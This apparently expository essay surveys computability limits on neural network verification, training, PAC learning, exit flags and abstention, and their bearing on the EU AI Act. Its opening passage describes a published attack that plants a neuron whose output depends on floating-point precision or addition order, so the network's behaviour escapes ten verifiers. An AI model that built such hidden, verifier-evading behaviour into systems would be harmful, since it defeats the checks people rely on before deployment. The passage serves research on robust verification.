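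An attacker can also make a network behave differently on different computers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that calculates 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 to an MNIST network. The neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and an output of 0 changes the network's labels. The network labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. The behaviour of another of their networks depended on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 98.11 per cent when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

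Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision. All ten also failed on the hardest of the networks whose hidden behaviour depended on the order of additions, although that network's hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The researchers argue that a verifier should cover every possible order because it is hard to know which ones a complex system will use. These are deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an ordinary network changes its labels between computers. They matter most when someone relies on a verifier's approval to deploy a network from an untrusted source.

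### Matching the proof to the arithmetic

One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the bound L for the real-number network and adds a bound on how far the floating-point scores can differ from the real-number scores anywhere within distance ε. The top score must exceed the others by enough to cover both the change that L allows and the rounding error. Using a larger L would not work, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The verifier rejected all the false guarantees that the searches had found, and takes milliseconds per input. It rejected few correct guarantees except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements of the network recovered most of them. The proof assumes a standard form of rounding, and the verifier program has no formal proof of correctness.

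Quantizing the network's internal calculations can remove the discrepancy. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the values that pass between layers to multiples of fixed step sizes. For example, if both are multiples of 1/16, every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. If the computer's total error in such a sum is less than 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. Every computer that meets this error limit then gives the same label, regardless of the order in which it adds the products. However, Jia and Rinard pointed out in 2020 that researchers know less about how to train and verify robust quantized networks.

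## Training a network on examples of a computable rule

A program that labels every input correctly may exist even if nobody knows what it is. Machine learning is a way to search for such a program using examples. In a Type 2 failure, no learning algorithm reliably finds one. Boche and colleagues give the training of neural networks as their main example of this failure.

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The architecture fixes the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, so training only chooses the weights, which from here on include the added constants.

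### The claim in Theorem 3.7

Theorem 3.7 of Boche and colleagues concerns networks with a single output, at least two layers, and at least three neurons in the first layer. For a fixed architecture of this kind, a fixed number n of examples and a fixed distance ε, every computable learning algorithm has a network with computable weights that it cannot recover. Whichever n examples of this network the algorithm receives, it returns weights more than ε away from all weights that produce the network's function.

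The theorem has to cover all such weights because different weights can produce the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Every network in the theorem is a program for the function it represents, so there is no Type 1 failure. Boche and colleagues conclude that no universal algorithm for training neural networks exists.

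### Small outputs that need large weights

The argument relies on networks whose outputs are nearly equal although their weights are very different. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce a spike of height h and half-width w at a point c:

s(x) = (h/w) × (ReLU(x - c + w) - 2 ReLU(x - c) + ReLU(x - c - w)).

If h is 0.001 and w is 10^-9, the output never differs by more than 0.001 from that of a network that always outputs 0, but the spike has a slope of one million. If no weight is larger than M, each of the three neurons contributes a slope of at most M², so the total is at most 3M². Producing this spike therefore requires at least one weight of 577 or more. Lower and much narrower spikes need even larger weights, without limit. Philipp Petersen, Mones Raslan and Felix Voigtlaender proved the general result for every activation function that is not a straight line and has a bounded slope.

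Boche and colleagues use a stronger statement, that all weights that produce the spike are far from all weights that produce the second network. They justify it by taking the second network to be the one that always outputs 0, but they consider only its smallest weights, and large weights can produce it too. If we multiply everything that goes into the spike's neurons by a million and divide the output weights by a million, the spike stays the same. Changing those smaller output weights to 0 then gives the zero function. Larger factors make this change smaller, which brings the two sets of weights as close together as we like.

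The stronger statement holds for some other pairs of three-neuron networks, such as one that computes a steep upward spike and another that computes a steep downward spike at a different place. Some neuron has a positive output weight in one network and a negative one in the other. These two weights can be close only if both are tiny, but then the neuron's other weights must be huge, and the constants that put its bend in the right place differ greatly between the two networks.

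### Two gaps in the proof

The key step is Lemma B.1 in the paper's appendix. Suppose a learning algorithm succeeds on two networks whose outputs are nearly equal but whose weights are far apart. The two networks produce nearly the same examples, so the algorithm should return nearly the same weights for both. These weights can't be close to those of both networks.

This reasoning has two gaps. First, it assumes that one degree of closeness between examples is enough everywhere, a property called uniform continuity. Computability guarantees only ordinary continuity, where the closeness required may depend on the examples. Squaring is computable but not uniformly continuous, because the same small change in x changes x² more when x is large. Second, the proof compares the two networks on the same sample inputs, but the theorem allows the sample inputs to depend on the network, so the algorithm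 might succeed on each network with different inputs.

The second gap matters because someone who knows the network could hide its weights in the sample inputs. Suppose all weights lie between -A and A, so that together they form a point in a cube. A program can compute a space-filling curve, which is a continuous path that passes through every point of the cube. A learning algorithm could ignore the sample outputs, read the first coordinate of the first sample input as a time, and return the point that the curve reaches at that time. For every network, some sample input then makes the algorithm return exactly the right weights.

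Because the theorem has no limit A, it still holds for algorithms that have to handle all real data, including data from an oracle. Such an algorithm computes a continuous function, which is bounded on any bounded region of data. The theorem's sample inputs come from a bounded region, and the outputs of a low spike lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm's weights stay below some bound B. A steep enough spike needs weights far larger than B.

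However, the paper's definition requires the algorithm to work only on computable numbers. This makes Theorem 3.7 false as printed, because a function that a machine can compute at every computable number between 0 and 1 may be unbounded. The following steps construct a counterexample.

1. Run all programs side by side, treating the output of program i as a name of a number. When program i outputs member i + 4, list the interval of radius 2^-(i+3) around it. Every computable number lies inside a listed interval, but the total length of the intervals is at most 1/2.
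2. Let d_k(x) be the distance from x to the nearest number outside the first k listed intervals. Let F(x) be the sum of max(0, 1 - 2^k × d_k(x)) over all k. Each term is 1 as long as x is uncovered, and all terms are 0 from some point after x is covered, so a machine can compute F(x) for every computable x. But the first k intervals never cover everything from 0 to 1, so F exceeds every bound.
3. Let a space-filling curve continue forever through larger and larger cubes. Given a first sample input x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, return the point that the curve reaches at time F(x).

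Repeatedly halving an interval shows that F takes every sufficiently large computable value at some computable x. Every network with computable weights therefore has a sample input from which this algorithm recovers it exactly. This refutes Corollary 3.9, which says that no algorithm can recover the function of every network from a suitable data set. The algorithm is not a practical way to train a network, but it shows that the theorem depends on who chooses the sample inputs.

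### Sample inputs fixed in advance

If the sample inputs are fixed before the network is known, the impossibility result is correct and has a short proof. Let w be the weights that the algorithm returns when all n outputs are 0. As the spikes get lower, the outputs at the sample inputs approach 0, so by continuity the returned weights approach w. But the weights needed to produce the spikes can grow without limit, so for some spike the algorithm is off by more than ε. This proof uses continuity at only one data set and keeps the inputs the same throughout, so it avoids both gaps.

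With ReLU neurons, the argument does not even need continuity. If a network's only nonzero outputs form a spike between two neighbouring sample inputs, its examples are identical to those of the zero network. No method, computable or not, can tell the two apart from these examples. The failure comes from having too few examples to determine the network, and computability contributes little.

### Approximate fits and integer weights

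Training is easier if the network only has to fit the data approximately. Boche and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.4 that an algorithm can always fit the training data to within any chosen ε, provided that some network of the given architecture produced the data. The algorithm goes through all networks with rational weights. For each network, it approximates the errors on the n examples to within, say, ε/4, and it stops when all n approximations are below ε/2. It eventually stops because rational numbers can approximate the original network's weights as closely as necessary.

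The algorithm can return different networks for the same data, depending on which approximations of the data it reads, as with tolerant comparison. It therefore computes a multivalued function, although the theorem states that the function is single-valued. The search is also far too slow to use, and a good fit on the training data does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs.

Theorem 4.5 covers new inputs by limiting the size of the weights, which also limits how fast the output can change. Suppose that the original and the learned network both have slopes of at most 10, and that they agree to within 0.05 at a training input. At a distance of 0.0025 from that input, they can differ by at most 0.05 + (10 + 10) × 0.0025 = 0.1. On the interval from 0 to 1, 200 evenly spaced examples therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.1 everywhere. With d input coordinates, a grid with the same spacing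 has 200^d points, which is far too many for images.

(The paper's formula for the safe distance assumes that slopes grow in proportion to the largest weight. In a network with L layers they can grow with its L-th power, so the safe distance has to be smaller. The theorem itself is not affected.)

These results all assume that a network of the chosen architecture produced the data. For arbitrary data, one could look for the best fit instead. Boche and colleagues cite a proof by Yunseok Lee, Boche and Kutyniok that no algorithm gets close to the best fit on every data set, even for simple networks.

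An algorithm can compare values exactly when the weights and inputs are integers. By Theorem 4.9, given any training data generated by an integer network, an algorithm can find an integer network that reproduces the data exactly. It tries integer networks one after another until one fits. By Theorem 4.8, an algorithm can recover the original network's whole function from a suitable data set. The proof encodes all the weights in a single sample input, which the algorithm then decodes. This is the integer version of the space-filling curve trick.

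Even with integer weights, no finite set of sample inputs fixed in advance can distinguish all the functions that networks can compute. The function ReLU(x - c + 1) - 2 ReLU(x - c) + ReLU(x - c - 1) has integer weights for every whole number c. It equals 1 at c and 0 at every other whole number, so among whole-number inputs, only c distinguishes it from the zero function. If the weights are also bounded, there are only finitely many networks. A fixed finite set of inputs can then distinguish all their functions, because one input is enough to separate any two that differ.

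### Stable networks that training misses

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that for certain classification problems, training with a fixed architecture always produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. A network is unstable if a tiny change to the input can change the label it assigns. The size of the stable networks has to vary with the input, which a fixed architecture doesn't allow.

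A network can be too small to label every input correctly. On the real line, a network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons has a score made up of at most 11 straight pieces, so it can cross the threshold between two labels at most 11 times. If the correct labels alternate over 13 separate intervals, they switch 12 times, so the network must mislabel some inputs. A larger network can make all 12 switches in the middle of the gaps between intervals, so that a small change to an input in one of the intervals doesn't change its label.

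This limit would also apply to a training procedure with unlimited computing power, so it isn't a result about computability. The same paper's second result is about computability. Networks that nearly minimise a standard cost function can exist even when no algorithm, including one that uses random numbers, can compute them with a probability better than 1/2.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

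Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) obtain sharper limits in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*. Their problems include reconstructing an image from a small number of measurements. For any whole numbers K > 2 and L, they prove that there are problems for which accurate networks exist but training has the following limits:

- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network that is correct to K digits with probability greater than 1/2.
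- Some algorithm can compute a network that is correct to K - 1 digits, but any such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm can compute a network that is correct to K - 2 digits from at most L training samples.

A small reconstruction problem shows where the first limit comes from. Given a and y, the task is to find the x₁ and x₂ with ax₁ + x₂ = y that minimize |x₁| + |x₂|. The answer is x₁ = y/a and x₂ = 0 if a is slightly above 1, and x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y if a is slightly below 1. For each fixed a, a very simple network maps every positive y to a correct answer. But an algorithm that receives a through the approximations 1, 1, 1, ... has to choose a network before the approximations determine which case applies.

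The two answers are about 1.4y apart, so any single answer is off by at least about 0.7y in one of the cases. If y is 2 × 10^-K, this error is about 1.4 × 10^-K, which is too large for K correct digits. The compromise x₁ = x₂ = y/2 is off by about 0.7y in both cases, which is accurate enough for K - 1 digits. An algorithm that tosses a coin to choose between the two answers is right half the time, and no algorithm can guarantee more than that. The example doesn't reproduce the limits on the amount of data. It is also easier than real training in one respect, because a single correct answer in the training data would reveal which case applies.

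Colbrook and colleagues also tested two types of network, their own FIRENETs and the older LISTA networks. On problems constructed for a given K, the errors of both types stayed between 10^-K and 10^-(K-1), and more precise input data made no difference. They also give conditions under which an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks for inverse problems. The number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

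### Separating two classes without error

A support-vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, that lies as far as possible from both. In *Turing Meets Machine Learning*, Boche, Böck and colleagues (2023) model this as separating the supports of two smooth functions. The support of a function is the region where it isn't 0, together with the region's edge. If the functions describe how likely each input is in each class, a boundary between the supports gives a classifier that never makes an error. The paper examines whether such boundaries and the distance between the supports can be computed.

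Suppose that f and g are functions on the real line, with f supported from 0 to 0.2 and g from 0.8 to 1, and that a machine outputs 0.5 as a dividing point after reading both to within 10^-9. If we add a smooth bump of height 10^-10 to f between 0.6 and 0.7, the values the machine read are still accurate to within 10^-9. It would therefore still output 0.5, which no longer separates the supports. If the machine reads more precisely, we can use a lower bump. So no algorithm can find a dividing point for every pair of separated supports, although some fraction always separates them.

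The bump also reduces the distance between the supports from 0.6 to 0.1, so no algorithm can compute this distance either. An algorithm can approach it from above by finding more and more points where f is not 0 and points where g is not 0, since the distance between a point of each kind is an upper bound. But it can never confirm that it has found the closest pair. If the training set is finite and some hyperplane separates it, a machine can compute the hyperplane with the widest margin. The difficulty comes from requiring zero error on every possible input.

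### Learning with a small probability of failure

Learning theory usually requires less than exact recovery. A learner is given a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate classifiers. It is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it has a sample function m that meets the following condition for every ε and δ. Given at least m(ε, δ) random examples from any probability distribution, the learner returns, with probability at least 1 - δ, a classifier whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest in the class.

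The VC dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class has a PAC learner exactly when this dimension is finite, but this theorem does not require the learner to be an algorithm. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with adding this requirement in 2020. In computable PAC learning, the learner and every classifier it returns must be algorithms.

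*On computable learning of continuous features* gives a class of classifiers on programs that separates the two notions. For each program e that halts, the class contains a classifier that gives label 1 to every program that halts after exactly as many steps as e, and label 0 to all others. Each of these classifiers is computable, because one can run e until it halts and then run the input program for the same number of steps.

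The class has VC dimension 1, because every classifier in it gives two programs the same label if they halt after the same number of steps, and otherwise none gives label 1 to both. The class is therefore PAC learnable, but no algorithm that always returns a member of the class can learn it. Suppose one could, and that it specified each classifier it returned by a halting program e. We could give it m(1/2, 1/2) copies of the example "program n has label 1". If n halts, some classifier in the class makes no error on this example, so the algorithm has to return an e that takes the same number of steps as n. We could then solve the halting problem by running e until it halts and checking whether n halts after the same number of steps.

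The paper states this result only for learners with a computable sample function. That condition is unnecessary, because the argument uses a single value of m, which a program can contain as a constant.

### Learning a threshold on the real numbers

Even a simple class causes difficulties when the inputs are real numbers. Suppose an unknown threshold c separates low numbers from high ones. A standard learner estimates c as the largest low example. That number is itself a possible input, and to classify it, the classifier would have to compare two equal numbers. Ackerman and colleagues avoid this by allowing only computable thresholds and only non-computable inputs, so a threshold never equals an input. Their learner searches a list of all fractions until it finds one between the low and the high examples.

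The learner needs few examples. Its estimate is off by more than ε on one side of c only if no example fell in a region of probability ε on that side. The probability that all m examples miss that region is at most (1 - ε)^m. With ε = 0.01 and m = 369, the probability of such an error on either side is below 5 per cent.

The same search works for every class whose classifiers a machine can compute from an index, if some classifier in the class fits all the examples. If none does, the learner has to find the one with the fewest errors, and it may never be able to rule out a better one later in the list. It can stop if it is given the number of different ways the class can label the inputs in the sample, because it can then search until it has found them all. A threshold, for example, can label n different numbers in n + 1 ways.

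A computable learner can also have a non-computable sample function, meaning that no program can calculate how many examples guarantee a given precision. Ackerman and colleagues construct such a learner by making the threshold learner less precise. Given n examples, it rounds its estimate down to a multiple of 2^-e, where e is the number of the n-th program on a list that contains each halting program once. Programs with small numbers eventually stop appearing, so the estimates become as precise as desired and the learner meets the PAC definition. But anyone who could compute the number of examples needed would know when all halting programs below a certain number had appeared, and could solve the halting problem.

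### Recent results on computable learners

When inputs are whole numbers, a class of classifiers has a computable PAC learner exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite, a result that Gourdeau and colleagues attribute to work published in 2022 and 2023. The effective VC dimension is finite if, for some k, an algorithm can take any k + 1 inputs and return a labelling of them that no classifier in the class produces. A finite ordinary VC dimension guarantees that such a labelling exists, but not that an algorithm can find it.

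Gourdeau and colleagues then add a robustness requirement. An adversary may replace each input with any member of a given set of alternatives, which can be infinite, and the classifier must label all of them correctly. They construct classes that have a computable PAC learner and also a robust PAC learner, but no learner that is both computable and robust. This happens even when a program can decide which alternatives the adversary may use. They also prove that being able to check by program whether a classifier is robust on a given example is neither necessary nor sufficient for computable robust learning.

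The counterexamples in this field tend to encode programs or proofs, as the class of halting times does. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2024) argues that this is unavoidable. It formalizes the idea of a "natural" class, one whose definition doesn't depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs. It then proves that every natural class with a PAC learner also has a computable PAC learner, under mild assumptions that include an algorithm being able to list the classifiers in the class.

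## Building a classifier that reports its own mistakes

Even when a correct program exists, training may return a classifier that mislabels some inputs. Such a classifier would still be useful if each mistake came with a reliable warning. An exit flag is a second algorithm that determines whether the classifier's label for a given input is correct. With an exit flag, a self-driving car could hand control to a person whenever its classifier was wrong.

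### Two-sided and one-sided exit flags

Boche and colleagues define exit flags for any real-valued function f, including classifiers. Let g be a computable function that approximates f, and let ε be a tolerance. The two-sided exit flag is 1 at x if f(x) and g(x) differ by less than ε, and 0 otherwise. If both functions output whole-number labels and ε is at most 1, the flag is 1 exactly when g gives the right label.

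There are two weaker versions. A success flag halts with 1 exactly when g is accurate enough on the input, and may run forever otherwise. A failure flag halts with 0 whenever g is not accurate enough on the input, and may run forever otherwise.

According to Proposition 4.1, the two-sided flag is computable exactly when the set of inputs where g is accurate enough is decidable. A success flag exists exactly when this set is semi-decidable, and a failure flag exists exactly when the set of remaining inputs is semi-decidable. This nearly restates the definitions, but it means results about decidable sets also apply to exit flags.

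With only two labels, a two-sided flag is as hard to compute as the correct labels, because a program can always find the correct label by keeping the classifier's label when the flag is 1 and switching to the other when it is 0. So if the ground truth is non-computable, no two-label classifier can have a two-sided flag.

By Corollary 4.3, on a connected domain such as an interval, an approximation g with a decidable set of accurate inputs exists if and only if some computable function approximates f to within ε everywhere. This is because the flag that marks accurate inputs is itself a classifier with two labels, and every computable classifier on an interval is constant. If the flag is always 1, g is accurate everywhere and the flag is unnecessary.

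The flag could also always be 0, a case missing from the corollary. Suppose the true label is 2 for numbers that are at least 0.5 and 1 for all others, and g always outputs 3. Then g is wrong everywhere, so a program that always prints 0 is a perfect flag, even though no algorithm computes the true labels. The corollary becomes correct if we also require g to be accurate on at least one computable input.

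On a domain with gaps, a two-sided flag can be useful even if no algorithm computes the labels. Suppose the domain again consists of intervals around the whole numbers. Inputs near an odd number have label 3, while inputs near 2n have label 1 if program n halts and label 2 if it runs forever. A classifier that always outputs 3 is right exactly near the odd numbers. A machine can recognise these inputs and refer all the others to a person.

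### An arctangent in place of the sign function

The sign function is 1 for positive numbers and -1 for negative ones. It jumps at 0, so no algorithm computes it. Boche and colleagues approximate it by g(x) = (2/π) × arctan(x), a smooth computable function that rises from -1 to 1. g is within ε = 0.1 of the sign function when the absolute value of x exceeds tan(0.45π), which is about 6.31. An algorithm for the success flag can compute closer and closer approximations of x until one proves that x is outside the interval from -6.31 to 6.31, and then output 1. It runs forever on inputs inside the interval.

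A steeper function makes the interval smaller. For example, (2/π) × arctan(1000x) is accurate enough whenever x is more than about 0.0063 from 0. But for any fixed ε < 1, no computable function stays within ε of the sign function on the whole line. It would have to be at least 1 - ε for every positive number and at most -1 + ε for every negative one, which is impossible because computable functions are continuous.

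The example depends on the value of the sign function at 0, which is usually defined as 0. The arctangent is also 0 there, so under this convention g is exactly right at 0 and badly wrong at every other number close to 0. A success flag would have to output 1 at 0 after reading finitely many approximations, so it would also output 1 for some tiny positive numbers, where g is wrong. Therefore, no success flag exists under the usual convention. Boche and colleagues' description of the accurate inputs is correct only if the sign of 0 is 1 or -1.

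### Which mistakes an algorithm can detect

A machine can sometimes detect every mistake a classifier makes on a non-computable problem, without ever raising a false alarm. Suppose the true label is 2 if x is above 0 and 1 otherwise, and the classifier always answers 1. No algorithm computes the true labels, but the classifier is wrong exactly on the positive numbers, which form a semi-decidable set, so a machine can detect every mistake. Boche and colleagues are therefore too broad when they describe these results, in their introduction, as showing that one cannot predict when an approximation to a non-computable problem will fail.

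For the same classifier, no algorithm can confirm all the right answers and no wrong ones, because any algorithm that confirms the answer at 0 also confirms it for some positive numbers, where it is wrong. An algorithm can still confirm the answer for every negative number, so the only right answer it misses is the one at 0.

If the classifier always answers 2 instead, it is right exactly on the positive numbers. An algorithm can confirm all the right answers but can't detect the mistake at 0. Similarly, if a classifier for the halting labels always answers "runs forever", an algorithm can detect each mistake by running the program until it stops. If the classifier always answers "halts", the same procedure confirms each right answer.

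When basins are intermingled, no computable classifier can have either kind of flag, because every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to the other well.

Even when a failure flag exists, it can take arbitrarily long to go up, so a minute without one doesn't show that the label is right. A success flag is safer because users can wait until it confirms a label before acting on that label.

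### Classifiers that answer correctly or not at all

A program can run a classifier together with its success flag and output the label only after the flag confirms that the label is correct. Every label the resulting classifier outputs is correct, but it may run forever.

*A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) defines classifiers so that they either output a label or never halt. One example is a support-vector machine that gives one label on each side of a hyperplane and no answer on the hyperplane itself. Another is a neural network that outputs a label if the label's score exceeds a fixed threshold of at least 0.5.

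Crook and colleagues explain why "no answer" shouldn't be an ordinary label. Suppose someone repeatedly distorts a picture of a cat until it is unrecognisable. If "no answer" were an ordinary label, there would be an exact, computable point at which the picture stopped showing a cat. In practice, a program can calculate in floating-point arithmetic, keep track of the rounding errors, and abstain when they are too large for it to determine the label. Such a program always halts, but it abstains on some inputs that a more precise calculation could label.

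The true labels determine which inputs a classifier of this kind can label. It can label every input except 0.5 when the true labels change at that threshold, but it can't label any input when they mark intermingled basins of attraction.

Crook and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can check several properties of these classifiers. One check takes an input x and a distance ε. It outputs 1 if every input within ε of x receives the same label, and 0 if it finds an input closer than ε whose label differs from that of x. Otherwise it gives no answer. For example, if a classifier labels inputs by whether they are above or below 0.5 and gives no label at 0.5, the check at x = 0.7 outputs 1 for ε = 0.1 and 0 for ε = 0.3. It never answers for ε = 0.2, because the range ends exactly at 0.5.

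To confirm that the labels from 0.6 to 0.8 are all the same, the check runs the classifier on more and more finite lists of approximations. Whenever the classifier outputs a label, that label holds for a whole interval of inputs. Finitely many of these intervals eventually cover the whole range, provided the classifier outputs a label for every real number in it. If it does so only for the computable ones, the intervals may never cover the whole range.

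Crook and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use the check to decide whether to trust its classifier on the current sensor data. But the check only compares the classifier's labels with each other, so a classifier that always answers "no obstacle" would pass it on every input.

Other checks can find mistakes if someone supplies a region where the true labels are known. For example, if a region contains only data from attacks on a computer network, an algorithm can search it for an input that the classifier labels "no attack". Crook and colleagues get more positive results than Boche and colleagues because they start from a computable classifier and ask about its behavior, while an exit flag has to compare the classifier with a ground truth that may not be computable. Crook and colleagues' procedures are theoretical and, they say, not meant for implementation.

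### Giving the checker more information

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) examines three things that could help a checker: reading the program that produces the input, consulting a list of correct answers, and tossing coins. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the task is to minimise total treatment time. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the best plan is 2 seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, every split of the dose takes the same time, so there are many correct answers.

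The question is a finite text that can describe each rate by a program, and many programs describe the same number. Bastounis and colleagues call a system a consistent reasoner if it answers correctly no matter how the question describes the numbers.

Suppose a₂ is fixed at 1/2 and a₁ varies. If each value of a₁ has only one permitted description, some program always answers correctly. It stores the description of a₁ = 1/2, for which any split is correct, and compares the rates for every other input. Those comparisons always finish because the rates differ. But if the program receives another description of 1/2, it compares two equal numbers forever.

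No program can always answer and always be correct if all descriptions are allowed. Suppose a program A always answers. We can write a program P for a₁ that contains A and can read its own text. P runs A on the question in which P describes a₁, and outputs 1/2 as its approximation until A answers. Suppose A answers after m steps. If A recommends only the second treatment, P makes a₁ equal to 1/2 + 2^-m, so only the first treatment is optimal. If A recommends anything else, P makes a₁ equal to 1/2 - 2^-m, so only the second is optimal. Either way, P's earlier approximations remain valid and A's answer is wrong.

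Adding irrelevant instructions to P gives infinitely many questions that A gets wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for programs written in MATLAB, at least one such question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than A itself. They call these wrong answers hallucinations and report that the chatbots ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solved one dosage problem but got another wrong. The theorem may not explain these errors, since chatbots can also make mistakes on problems that an ordinary program solves. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that AI systems should learn when to abstain. It doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models are consistent reasoners in this sense.

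A checker can fail even if it has access to a correct answer for every question. Suppose that a₁ is at most 1/2 and that the listed answer is always the second treatment. If a program outputs 2 seconds of the first treatment, its answer is correct only if the rates are equal, and the checker can't determine that from the listed answer. This problem arises only when questions can have several correct answers. If each input had a single correct label, the checker could compare the program's label with the one on the list.

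Coin tosses don't help either, according to another theorem in the paper. If a randomised checker is right with probability greater than 1/2 on every input in some collection, an ordinary program can replace it on that collection. The program simulates the checker on all possible sequences of coin tosses and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each verdict. Only the correct verdict's total can exceed 1/2, so the program outputs a verdict as soon as its total does.

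Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI system is either completely certain of its answers or no better than a coin toss, but this is true only of guarantees that hold for every input. A checker that fails on some inputs can still be right on 99.9 per cent of the inputs it actually receives.

### Giving up after a time limit

For the dosage problems, Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system can avoid wrong answers by sometimes answering "I don't know". Given a question and a time limit of M minutes, it returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". In the example with a₂ = 1/2, it can compare increasingly accurate approximations of the two rates. If the rates differ, it answers correctly once M is large enough, but if they are equal, it returns "I don't know" for every M.

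If the program answers "I don't know" after ten minutes, we therefore can't tell whether an eleventh minute would have been enough. No program can do without the time limit and still solve every problem that has a single correct answer, because it would have to recognise when the rates are equal. Bastounis and colleagues define the "I don't know" function, which is 1 on the questions that the system eventually answers and 0 on the rest. If the system is never wrong, the set of questions it eventually answers must be semi-decidable. Boche and colleagues give the same condition for a success flag.

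Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a system can give a correct answer for which no proof exists. For an example of a correct answer that is hard to prove, let a₁ be 1/2 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and slightly above or below 1/2 if it is false, depending on a property of the first counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the recommendation to use only the second treatment is correct, but proving that it is correct requires proving the conjecture or at least ruling out one kind of counterexample. A system that has to justify every answer must therefore abstain on some questions it could have answered correctly by luck.

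A time limit also weakens an example from Boche and colleagues, who argue that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will ask for human help whenever computability limits its performance. They are right if the car may ask only when its label would be wrong. But a car that asks whenever it hasn't confirmed a label in time will never act on a wrong label, as long as its sensor readings are within their error bounds and the true labels have an exact definition. The drawback is that it sometimes asks when its label would have been right. Near a threshold, whether it asks can also depend on which approximations it receives, as with any tolerant comparison.

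### Guarantees about groups of inputs

Many classifiers, such as those that recognise cats, have no exact definition of the true labels that a success flag could use. Selective prediction and conformal prediction need only correctly labelled examples. Their guarantees apply to inputs drawn from the same source as those examples, but don't certify any particular answer.

A selective classifier answers only if its confidence score is above a chosen threshold. Its performance is measured by the share of inputs it answers and the error rate among those answers. If it is tested on new random examples and answers 1,000 of them without a mistake, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on answered inputs is below 0.3 per cent. This assumes that the same examples were not used to choose the threshold.

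Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. Suppose we have 99 labelled examples that we did not use in training.

1. For each example, calculate a score that measures how badly the correct label fits the input according to the classifier. For instance, the score could be 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that label.
2. Arrange the 99 scores in increasing order and take the 90th.
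3. For a new input, output every label whose score is no greater than this value.

If the new example comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The set leaves out the correct label only if this score is in the last ten places, so it contains the correct label with probability at least 90 per cent. This holds for any classifier, although a bad one will often produce sets with many labels.

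A program could answer when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise, but its answers could be correct less than 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 500 contain a single label and 100 omit the correct label. If all 100 are single-label sets, 20 per cent of the answers will be wrong. To control the error rate of the answers, one has to measure it separately, as in selective prediction.

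Statistical methods can give an answer in cases that a classifier that is never wrong must leave undecided. In the system with base-3 digits, for example, no algorithm can confirm that a start is trapped. But once the height has fallen to 2^-10, the answer "trapped" is right in about 99.9 per cent of cases. This calculation requires random starts, and it does not identify the exceptions.

A guarantee about a classifier's error rate can fail when the source of the inputs changes. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and a learned classifier uses 0.499. If the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is wrong on 0.1 per cent of them. If they are later uniformly distributed between 0.499 and 0.501, it is wrong on half of them. A classifier that answers only after confirming which side of 0.5 the input lies on would still never be wrong, but it would need more precise readings.

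Boche and colleagues acknowledge that it's possible to measure how often an approximation fails, but they focus on guarantees for specific inputs. They also write that where algorithmic verification can't provide strong enough guarantees, less strict measures such as statistical testing must suffice. This matters for their conclusions about the law.

### Whether digital computers can satisfy the EU AI Act

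The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers and users of AI systems, with stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche and colleagues argue that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware. They treat computability as a precondition for trustworthiness. If no algorithm can compute the ground truth, no digital system can guarantee correct results, and they conclude that none can satisfy a strict demand for trustworthiness.

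Boche and colleagues define the three principles behind the argument in their paper on mathematical algorithm design. Algorithmic transparency requires that the factors determining a decision be visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for harm. The right to explanation entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and how each contributed to the decision. Boche and colleagues regard transparency as the basis for the other two.

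They then define an implementation on a Turing machine as transparent if any two names of the same real input lead to the same outcome. A tolerant comparison does not meet this mathematical definition, but its decision is transparent in the ordinary sense, because an operator can explain it completely by stating, for example, that the sensor reported 0.502 and the limit was 0.5.

An implementation can also pass the test without being understandable. A neural network with billions of weights may compute a score that depends only on the input, while nobody can say why a particular input scores so highly. Boche and colleagues partly accept this, since they call a transparent implementation a minimum requirement and say that a deep learning model would still need further analysis.

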